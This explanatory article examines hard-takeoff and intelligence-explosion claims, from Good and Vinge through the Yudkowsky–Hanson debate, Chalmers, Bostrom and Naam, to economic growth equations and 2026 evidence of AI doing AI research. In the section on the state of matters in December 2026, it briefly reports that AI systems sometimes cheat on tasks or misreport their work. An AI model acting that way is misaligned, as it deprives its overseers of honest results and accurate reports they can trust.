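# Hard-takeoff Singularity claims and mainstream science and engineering

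## The hard-takeoff claim and its parts

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability within days, months or about a year. Feedback would supposedly drive this rise, as AI systems help to design better AI systems, which are then better at design. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades, with intermediate stages that people can observe and respond to. People often call a hard takeoff "the Singularity", although one of the best-known users of that word does not expect a sudden break.

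The idea dates from the 1960s, but for most of the time since then there was little evidence to test it against. AI companies now use their own systems to do AI research, so economists and evaluators have begun to measure what earlier writers could only imagine.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) made the original argument in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence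 Explosions* that the explosion depends on repetition, with the first machine designing a second, the second designing a third, and so on. In this passage, Good gives no estimate of how long each round would take and no reason to think that the tenth machine would be as easy to design as the second.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good at length and applied the word "Singularity" to the idea. He meant a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because technology has created entities with greater than human intelligence. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, but apparently for technical progress in general. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and AI only one way to achieve it. He also listed computer networks that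 "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected superhuman minds to create still smarter ones on ever shorter timescales, beginning between 2005 and 2030.

The mechanism is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in 2001. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of an AI system asked to find a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the system relies on such an algorithm itself, it can install the improved version and take on the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky argued that farming and science also helped people to invent more, but that neither rewired the human brain. He expected a "FOOM", in which one system would, within weeks or hours, become far smarter than anything else around and able to produce quickly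 what would take people decades. Most critics objected to the speed, but the economist Robin Hanson objected more to the idea that a single system would leave the rest of the world behind.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the word "Singularity" with a different claim. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes technology as a whole speeding up along a smooth curve, with the rate of progress doubling about every decade and new techniques taking over when old ones reach their limits. His Singularity is the nearly vertical stretch of that curve. It would look abrupt to people living through it, but mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates stay finite. A long record of steady exponential progress in computing would therefore support Kurzweil's claim, but it would be little evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction that the old curve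 will break once AI does the research.

Writers draw the line between hard and soft takeoff in slightly different places. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum that has hosted much of the debate, gives minutes, days or months for a hard takeoff and years or decades for a soft one. A rise lasting one year falls between the two. It counts as hard if the distinction depends on whether society has time to react, since few governments can recognise a new kind of danger, pass a law and enforce it in twelve months. In every version, takeoff starts from roughly human-level AI. How long takeoff lasts is therefore a separate question from when it starts, and someone who expects human-level AI very soon can still expect a soft takeoff.

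### Three claims in one

Good's "unquestionably" covers a lot of ground. The hard-takeoff claim contains three separate statements, and each needs its own evidence:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The acceleration sustains itself. Progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.
3. The result is fast and very large, carrying AI from human level to far beyond it within about a year.

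The first claim can be true even if the others are false. Suppose researchers at a laboratory spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. They build an AI system that writes code instantly. Research now goes twice as fast, so AI has sped up AI research. The next system arrives in half the usual time and is more capable in every respect, but there is no coding time left to save, and the experiments take as long as before. Research therefore continues at twice its original pace. The speedup happened only once, though it matters a good deal to the laboratory and its competitors because ten years of progress now take five.

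The second statement can also hold without the third. A process might keep accelerating, but so slowly that each doubling of speed takes a decade. Or it might accelerate rapidly for a few months and then reach a limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this pattern a "growth spurt" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think it is likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model-building much more than with others.

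Yudkowsky thought that only some feedback loops were strong enough to produce a hard takeoff. His example of a weak one was the chip maker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design better computers. He guessed that if those engineers were given sealed machines from ten years in the future, the doubling time of computing power would shift from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen. If the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips, though, the same machines would make them work dramatically faster. The test is how much a process speeds up when its output is improved. Hanson replied that things can encourage each other's growth in a loop without that growth accelerating, and asked where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one. That was a fair complaint, and in 2008 nobody had the numbers to answer it.

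Writers use the same terms to mean different things, which has made the dispute harder to follow. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing nearly all the research with a little AI help to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains fizzle out. Other writers reserve the term for full automation. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which happens in some equations but presumably not in reality. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that years of advances would arrive in months or less, which is closer to ordinary usage and could actually happen. So an announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may be true and still establish only the first of the three statements.

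### How an AI model gets better

The strength of the loop depends on what goes into it. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make the right answer more likely. In later stages, called post-training, developers use worked examples, human ratings of the model's answers, and tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. A large training run can take three months or more.

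Developers can improve the next model by using more training compute (the computing power that goes into training the released model), more or better data, or better algorithms. The algorithms include the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the way training uses each example. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching a given level of ability takes half as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues measure this progress by the cost of training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. By 2026 better algorithms had cut that cost by a factor of 700, halving it roughly every nine months.

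Better algorithms come from experiments. A researcher has an idea, writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares them. If the change helps, the researcher tries it again at a larger size, since some improvements disappear as models grow. These experiments use a lot of computing power, known as experimental compute. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. Research also takes skilled people and, increasingly, computing power to run the AI systems that work alongside them.

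The feedback loop works through these inputs. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps find still better algorithms. AI can also help design chips, but factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a new model can start work on its successor almost immediately. Chan and colleagues, like most recent writers on the subject, therefore focus on an explosion driven by software alone.

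Economists describe the strength of each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one percent more experimental compute brings 0.4 percent more algorithmic improvements per month, the elasticity is 0.4. If that elasticity stays constant, doubling the compute brings about 32 percent more improvements per month.

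Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that one percent more algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5 percent more capable, and one percent more capability lets a laboratory find improvements 0.8 percent faster. One percent more efficiency then speeds up the finding of improvements by 0.4 percent. The loop helps, but efficiency has risen by more than the pace of improvement, so progress in percentage terms slows down if nothing else changes. In principle, this answers Hanson's question, because the line between a strong influence and a weak one is a number that people can try to estimate.

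"Capable" is harder to quantify. Researchers mostly rely on two measures. The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability on a single scale, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale's units have no everyday meaning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version called AECI.

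The other measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Both measures have flaws, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and neither defines a level that counts as "vastly superhuman". They are more useful for judging whether progress is speeding up than how far it might go.

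### Where matters stand in December 2026

The first of the three statements is no longer speculative. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, report that by Anthropic's own count, AI wrote over 80 percent of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reports a more telling figure, since code is only part of research. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. METR, which had access to internal data, has also attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

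AI systems still have obvious gaps: they sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Even when AI writes a large share of the code, progress does not speed up to match, because the other work still takes time, just as instant coding only doubled the speed of the imaginary laboratory.

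On the second statement, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues accept that the feedback has not yet reached that threshold. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, and they think the early evidence favours an explosion after that. Sceptics expect ideas to become harder to find as AI gets better at looking for them, and they expect limited computing power and slow experiments to restrict any remaining speed-up.

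## Arguments from the nature of intelligence

Before anyone could watch AI do AI research, people based their arguments about takeoff on things they could observe, such as the evolution of the brain, the growth of economies and the kinds of problems that computers can't solve. Both sides still rely on these arguments because a hard takeoff would take AI far beyond the range anyone has measured.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

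The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's three sentences as a list of premises, so that a critic would have to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

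1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A war, a ban, or a lack of interest in building successors might stop them. Chalmers thought that unwillingness or deliberate prevention was the most likely reason for the argument to fail in practice.

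Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods of creating intelligence cannot be refined to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction is one example, and copying a brain is another, because a more exact copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning can be improved, because developers can refine the learning algorithm and train for longer. Someone who rejects the premise has to believe that human intelligence is the upper limit, either of intelligence itself or of what people can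 build, and there is little reason to think so.

The third premise is Good's own. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some margin, and every system builds a successor that beats it by at least the same margin, enough rounds will lead to AI++. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10 percent more capable than its maker, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

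Chalmers recognised this as the weak point, and his evidence for it was thin. He observed that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person allowed the computing pioneer Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent and designed no computers. Both objections seem right. The example shows that large returns are possible at one moment, but the thesis requires them to continue for dozens of generations.

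Even if every premise is true, the conclusion falls short of a hard takeoff. Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would be reasonable. Those 49 generations would take about half a century at a year each and less than a year at a week each, and the premises don't determine how long a generation takes. Chalmers adds a separate argument for speed, which he calls the "speed explosion". If computers double in speed every two years of their designers' working time, and the designers themselves run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. Physical limits would interrupt it. Yudkowsky published a version of this argument in 1996 and later stopped relying on it.

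Another question is what is supposed to be growing. A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk complained, in an article for IEET, a technology think tank, that he would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper does define them, but it relies on a comparison with a mouse, which does not measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale. He therefore drops the word "intelligence" and considers any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, then asks which other abilities rise along with it. This version suits present-day AI rather well, and it shows that an explosion in programming skill need not bring an explosion in all other abilities.

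### What Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) is the most detailed case for a hard takeoff from this period. Yudkowsky asks what return a mind gets from working to improve itself, and he introduces the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below one, and grows if k is above one. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Without the delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

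An AI's growth depends on how much it gains from each round of self-improvement and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky describes three cases. In a "fizzle", improvements become harder so quickly that self-improvement peters out. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy. In an "explosion", one AI improves its own software far faster than anyone can build a chip factory. He expected an explosion, mainly on evidence from the fossil record.

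Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use about a fifth of the body's energy. Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains that improvements in how the brain worked made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. If extra thinking had brought little further benefit, a mutation that let the brain do the same thinking with less energy would have led to a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. He also infers that greater intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware, since a factor of four was enough. He acknowledges that this gives almost no information about the size of the returns.

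His other argument is that if each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution would have taken longer. Instead, about 3.2 million years separate the fossils he takes for *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from us. Stronger natural selection for intelligence could have offset the growing difficulty. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably did strengthen, but he thinks the mathematics of genetics limits how much this can explain. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by 3 percent has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000 it needs about 875 generations to do so. If the benefit of each further mutation had shrunk to almost nothing, most of the mutations would have disappeared and evolution would have stalled.

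Yudkowsky then argues that feedback would speed up this growth. Under roughly constant selection pressure, intelligence rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate. A mind that improves itself would get better at doing so as it became more intelligent, so its growth along the same path should accelerate. He also expects engineers to find the path easier because they can plan ahead, which natural selection cannot.

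Yudkowsky himself sets out the best objection at length. The enormous difference between humans and chimpanzees may come mostly from language, which let our ancestors pass on knowledge that accumulated over generations until billions of people could build on it. On this view, a species can cross that threshold only once, and AI systems that learn from human writing have already inherited the benefit. Yudkowsky replies that humans may well have crossed several such thresholds but are unlikely to have crossed them all. People still cannot copy a skill from one head to another, rewrite their own brains or move onto better hardware. His reply is reasonable, but it is a judgement of plausibility, and he concedes that records of past growth can hardly settle it.

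Fossils give some reason to think that improvement does not become drastically harder around the human level. But they don't show how long an AI would need for each round of self-improvement, which further limits their use as evidence for a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky's own range for the time from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence is seconds to years.

### Faster minds and more copies

Yudkowsky considers a mind that thinks faster and a thousand copies of such a mind, both of which are easier to imagine than a mind that thinks better. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor carries out billions of sequential steps per second. This difference in speed matters because many discoveries depend on earlier ones, and adding people cannot shorten the sequence.

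Faster thinking speeds up research only where thinking is the slow part. Yudkowsky suggests that if a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, their brains must be limiting its progress more than its instruments are. Most laboratories do close, but telescopes and particle accelerators run on full schedules, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little because they would still have to wait for telescope time. By this test, modern AI research looks more like astronomy, since its expensive chips run through the night. Yudkowsky answers that a fast mind would put its effort into whatever was holding it back and would get more out of existing data. He admits that building new instruments takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, so the delay could be real.

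The argument about copies starts from Yudkowsky's view that science made no more progress between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite having vastly more scientists. If this is because discoveries have become harder or must come in sequence, a million AI researchers would face the same problem. But Yudkowsky mostly blames human limitations. Each scientist needs decades of education, explains ideas through slow speech and works inside a bureaucracy, whereas a trained AI can simply be copied.

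Yudkowsky supports this with a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people playing over the internet. The result suggests that groups waste most of their brainpower. But Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions during the game, and Yudkowsky added a note that this weakens the evidence substantially. His broader claim about science rests on what he calls a distant grasp of most fields. He thought better-designed minds would matter most, followed by larger or faster minds, and then sheer numbers.

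### One project against the world

Robin Hanson disagreed with much of this, although he also expected very fast growth. He had modelled an economy in which computers run simulated human brains as workers, and he forecast that such an economy would take between a month and a year to double in size. He debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and, according to LessWrong's guide to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011.

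Hanson doubted that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world because he thought growth comes from many small innovations, which spread through an economy by trade and imitation. An AI project that makes a useful discovery will usually earn more by selling it than by keeping it to itself, and it depends on thousands of discoveries made elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares such a project to a novelist, who does better by selling a book and buying other people's books than by keeping the manuscript at home. If AI works like that, the leader stays a little ahead of its rivals while the whole field speeds up.

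Yudkowsky agreed that ideas usually spread, and used this to explain why the most advanced country does not keep pulling ahead. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3, because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. But chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell behind for good. The question for AI is therefore whether one project can use another's improvements. He expected the designs to be too different for easy exchange. He also argued that very high returns would outweigh everything else. A seven-day lead means little in an ordinary industry, but it could be decisive if the leader's abilities leap on the seventh day.

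Events have favoured Hanson on the similarity of designs. He predicted that successful techniques would crowd out the variety of early approaches, and the leading companies now train broadly similar neural networks. Yudkowsky had partly conceded the point by 2013, when he noted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas. However, the companies keep many of their methods secret. Nobody has yet seen the very high returns on which Yudkowsky's other argument depends.

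They also disagreed about method, which may be why neither persuaded the other. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson said that the concepts he relied on most came from the study of economic growth. He later argued, in *Foom Debate, Again*, that people should reason with categories that have proved useful on real problems until they "actually see substantial AI self-growth". Yudkowsky replied that this approach, the outside view, works well for a software project that resembles earlier ones, but that for something new, everyone picks a different comparison. Kurzweil chose the history of computer chips, Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry, and an online critic chose prophecies of a new world, all of which have failed.

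Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's model included more minds but not smarter ones, which would bias its growth estimates downwards. Hanson answered that leaving something out of a model does not mean considering it negligible. That is true, but it leaves the effect of smarter minds unknown. Even if Hanson was right about sharing, a hard takeoff could still happen across many companies at once.

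François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, went further than Hanson in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so there is no general-purpose intelligence that a machine could increase without limit. In his view, people's abilities come mostly from language, books, tools and institutions that many people built over a long time, and a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. He added that science is already a self-improving system, and that it has needed exponentially more resources to maintain roughly steady progress.

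The best reply to Chollet is that chimpanzees can live in the same surroundings as people, with the same books within reach, and none has learned algebra. The mind must therefore account for a good part of the difference. Yudkowsky also preferred to picture a powerful AI as a whole civilisation in a box, thinking very fast and connected to the outside world by a slow internet line. He thought the image of a lone genius in a locked room was misleading. Chollet's point works well against a single program that rewrites itself in isolation, but less well against thousands of AI systems inside a company that already has the books, tools and computers. Those systems would still have to wait for experiments.

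### Effort against difficulty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the whole question as a fraction:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is the effort that one more unit of intelligence requires. If the AI does the design work, optimization power increases with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, growth is faster still. In one of Bostrom's examples, the AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18 months.

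Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Developers could give the AI far more to read or run it on more hardware. If the first AI were a simulated brain, they could quickly simplify the simulation. People might also be only one insight away from building a superintelligence. Thorstad finds that most of these reasons describe ordinary progress and don't show that it would be fast enough or last long enough. The missing-insight argument only restates the hope that recalcitrance is low. As evidence for falling recalcitrance, Bostrom used the history of computer hardware, supposing that its capability had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But by one estimate, the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

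That correction weakens Bostrom's most dramatic example, but a hard takeoff does not require falling recalcitrance. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. With exponential growth, that would take about ten months if intelligence doubled every month, or twenty years if it doubled every two years, as in Thorstad's illustration. The fraction helps organise the problem, but the doubling time cannot be derived from it.

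Thorstad also makes a general case for scepticism. An extraordinary claim about growth, he argues, needs extraordinary evidence, and fast growth in the past is not enough. In 1960 a well-known model of world population predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected a levelling-off at around 11 billion. He has four more specific objections:

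- **Ideas become harder to find.** Research is like fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and a cleverer angler faces the same pond.
- **One slow step can delay everything.** Making nine-tenths of a process instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold.
- **Physical limits apply.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions, and the parts of a transistor are approaching the size of atoms.
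- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponentially more computing power has brought only steady, linear gains.

The fishing argument is the most important but is incomplete. Harder problems slow research only if effort does not grow fast enough to compensate, and in the feedback loop effort grows too. Thorstad himself notes that several models of explosive growth already include declining returns. Still, the argument shifts the burden of proof, because showing that better AI leads to better research is no longer enough.

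The other objections vary in strength. A tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, which might or might not be enough for a hard takeoff. Physical limits exist, but as Chalmers says, there is little reason to think that human brains are close to them. Whether gains are linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a straight line on the rating chart is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously right for intelligence, which is a difficulty for both Thorstad and the people he criticises.

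### Naam's square law

In 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam tried to show with simple arithmetic that a hard takeoff is very unlikely. The difficulty of many problems grows much faster than their size. In chemistry, for example, even the quickest approximate methods for simulating molecules need four times the computing power when the number of particles doubles. Naam asked what would happen if the difficulty of designing an intelligence also rose with the square of its level of intelligence.

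Suppose a human design team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team, so it can complete a task that is twice as difficult. It can therefore build a successor with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is only about 70 percent of its own. That successor would build an even less intelligent AI.

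These figures are inconsistent, because by the same rule the team could never have built an AI with an intelligence of 2. Naam changed them in an updated version of *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. The new figures follow if the team's work was enough to handle a difficulty of 4, which an intelligence of 2 requires. The AI does twice that work in the same time, so it can handle a difficulty of 8 and build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or 2.83, a gain of about 40 percent. The next gain is 19 percent, and the series approaches a limit of 4, twice the intelligence of the first AI.

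The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI can always match itself by making a copy. The revised version still assumes that every designer starts from nothing. Suppose instead that each AI starts from a copy of itself and has to work only on the difference in difficulty between its own level and the next. The first AI then reaches √(4 + 8), or 3.46, and its successors reach about 5.1 and 6.8. There is no longer a limit, and intelligence climbs by nearly the same amount each round. With fixed hardware and rounds of equal length, a square law therefore gives steady growth rather than a hard takeoff.

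So if the square law is true, Naam's conclusion holds up better than his arithmetic. But he offers the law only as an analogy with chemistry, and Gwern gives several reasons to distrust such analogies. Theorems about computational difficulty usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling-salesman problem, is practically impossible in the worst case, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. The theorems also leave out speed and resources. Two machines may face the same rising difficulty while one runs a thousand times faster, and a machine that needs more computing power may be able to buy it.

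Gwern's last point is that an AI can win by solving a problem better than its competitors, even if its solution is imperfect, and that small advantages add up in business and war as they do in chess. In 2016 the best chess program was rated about 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2,882. With that gap, the program would score about 94 percent of the points in single games and, if there were no draws, win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

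These replies are convincing against the claim that computational difficulty will keep AI weak. They give less support to the claim of a hard takeoff, because an AI could gain a decisive advantage over people through decades of slow improvement. Gwern concludes only that such theorems offer little guidance either way.

Naam also pointed to Intel, where using chips to help design chips has produced steady progress but no explosion. Yudkowsky's earlier answer, that Intel's engineers do not run on the chips, explains this case fairly well, but it no longer applies once AI does the engineering.

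William Hertling, another science-fiction writer, agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff, but for a more practical reason. In his example, the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and another hour to check that nothing else has become worse. Testing them one at a time would take 1.4 years. Hertling doubted that anyone could spare enough computers to test many at once. His argument depends on that guess, since running ten tests in parallel would cut the time to seven weeks. He still expected a soft takeoff. If computing power kept doubling every eighteen months, an AI that once needed 10,000 computers would need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Machines could then outnumber and outpace people without designing a smarter successor.

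## The mathematics of a self-improving system

Bostrom's fraction and Naam's square law both relate how capable an AI system is to how fast it improves. Economists write such a relation as a differential equation and solve it to get capability over time. They can then work out which assumptions lead to a fizzle, which to steady growth and which to an explosion.

### Growth below, at and above the threshold

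The simplest equation of this kind is:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k scales this rate. The exponent r is an elasticity, meaning that when A goes up by one percent, the rate goes up by about r percent.

If r is exactly 1, the speed rises in proportion to A, so growth is exponential, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If r is below 1, the speed rises proportionally less than A, so the percentage growth rate falls. At r = 0, for example, A gains the same amount every year. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The table shows A for three values of r, starting from A = 1 with k = 1.

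| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30.4 | 134 | 312,500,000 |

With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes about eight months, and each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into five years, so A goes to infinity at year five. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. With A = 1 at the start, it arrives after 1/(k(r − 1)) years, a formula that *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives in a more general form. If r were 1.02, the singularity would arrive after fifty years.

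Even in the fizzle at r = 0.8, A never stops rising, and it exceeds four million after a century. By then, though, its proportional growth rate has fallen to about a twentieth of its initial value.

The three paths are hard to tell apart in the first year. Measurements of AI progress are noisy, and Ord warns that near the threshold they may not show which path a system is on.

He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that some other effect must take over before that point. Exponential growth describes bacteria well until their food runs out. An equation with r above 1 could likewise describe AI well for a while, but it must stop working by the date it gives for the singularity.

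### From human researchers to AI researchers

The value of r depends on how research works. Most recent models of the feedback loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's work, A is the stock of ideas, and in the AI version, it is algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity.

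The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41 percent, because some researchers pursue the same ideas or get in each other's way.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage growth rate of A halves each time a team doubles A. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the US economy as a whole, assuming λ is 1.

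The loop is weak as long as people do the research, because a better algorithm doesn't produce more human researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1 if ideas get even slightly harder to find. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed out that exponential growth then cannot last unless the population grows. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. If λ is 1, β is 2 and the number of researchers rises by 4 percent a year, A rises by 2 percent a year.

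It can produce more AI researchers, however. If each copy of an AI system needs half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. When AI does all the research, the research workforce is the computing power available, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the simple growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 if λ is larger than β.

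Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, which raises their combined output by 41 percent, but each further percentage gain becomes 32 percent harder to achieve. The extra output slightly outweighs the extra difficulty, so the growth rate rises by about 7 percent with every doubling. If β is 0.6, the difficulty rises by 52 percent and the growth rate falls by about 7 percent with every doubling. A modest change in how fast ideas get harder to find therefore determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

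Economists often express the same condition as a ratio, λ/β, called the returns to research. This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when r does, and most later estimates of the loop's strength take this form.

More computing power makes C^λ larger, which raises the overall pace but, unlike a change in λ or β, doesn't change r. A company that buys more chips moves faster along the same kind of curve, at least in this model, where chips are used only to run AI researchers and experiments always have enough computing power.

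According to Ord, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff used this substitution in 1985 for AI researchers who both work on faster chips and run on them. His calculation produced the series of shrinking doubling times that Chalmers later called the speed explosion. The roboticist Hans Moravec showed around 2000 that the series can finish in a finite time even if the chips don't improve exponentially. It does if the tenth generation is a hundred times faster than the first and the hundredth is ten thousand times faster, but it never finishes if they are only ten and a hundred times faster.

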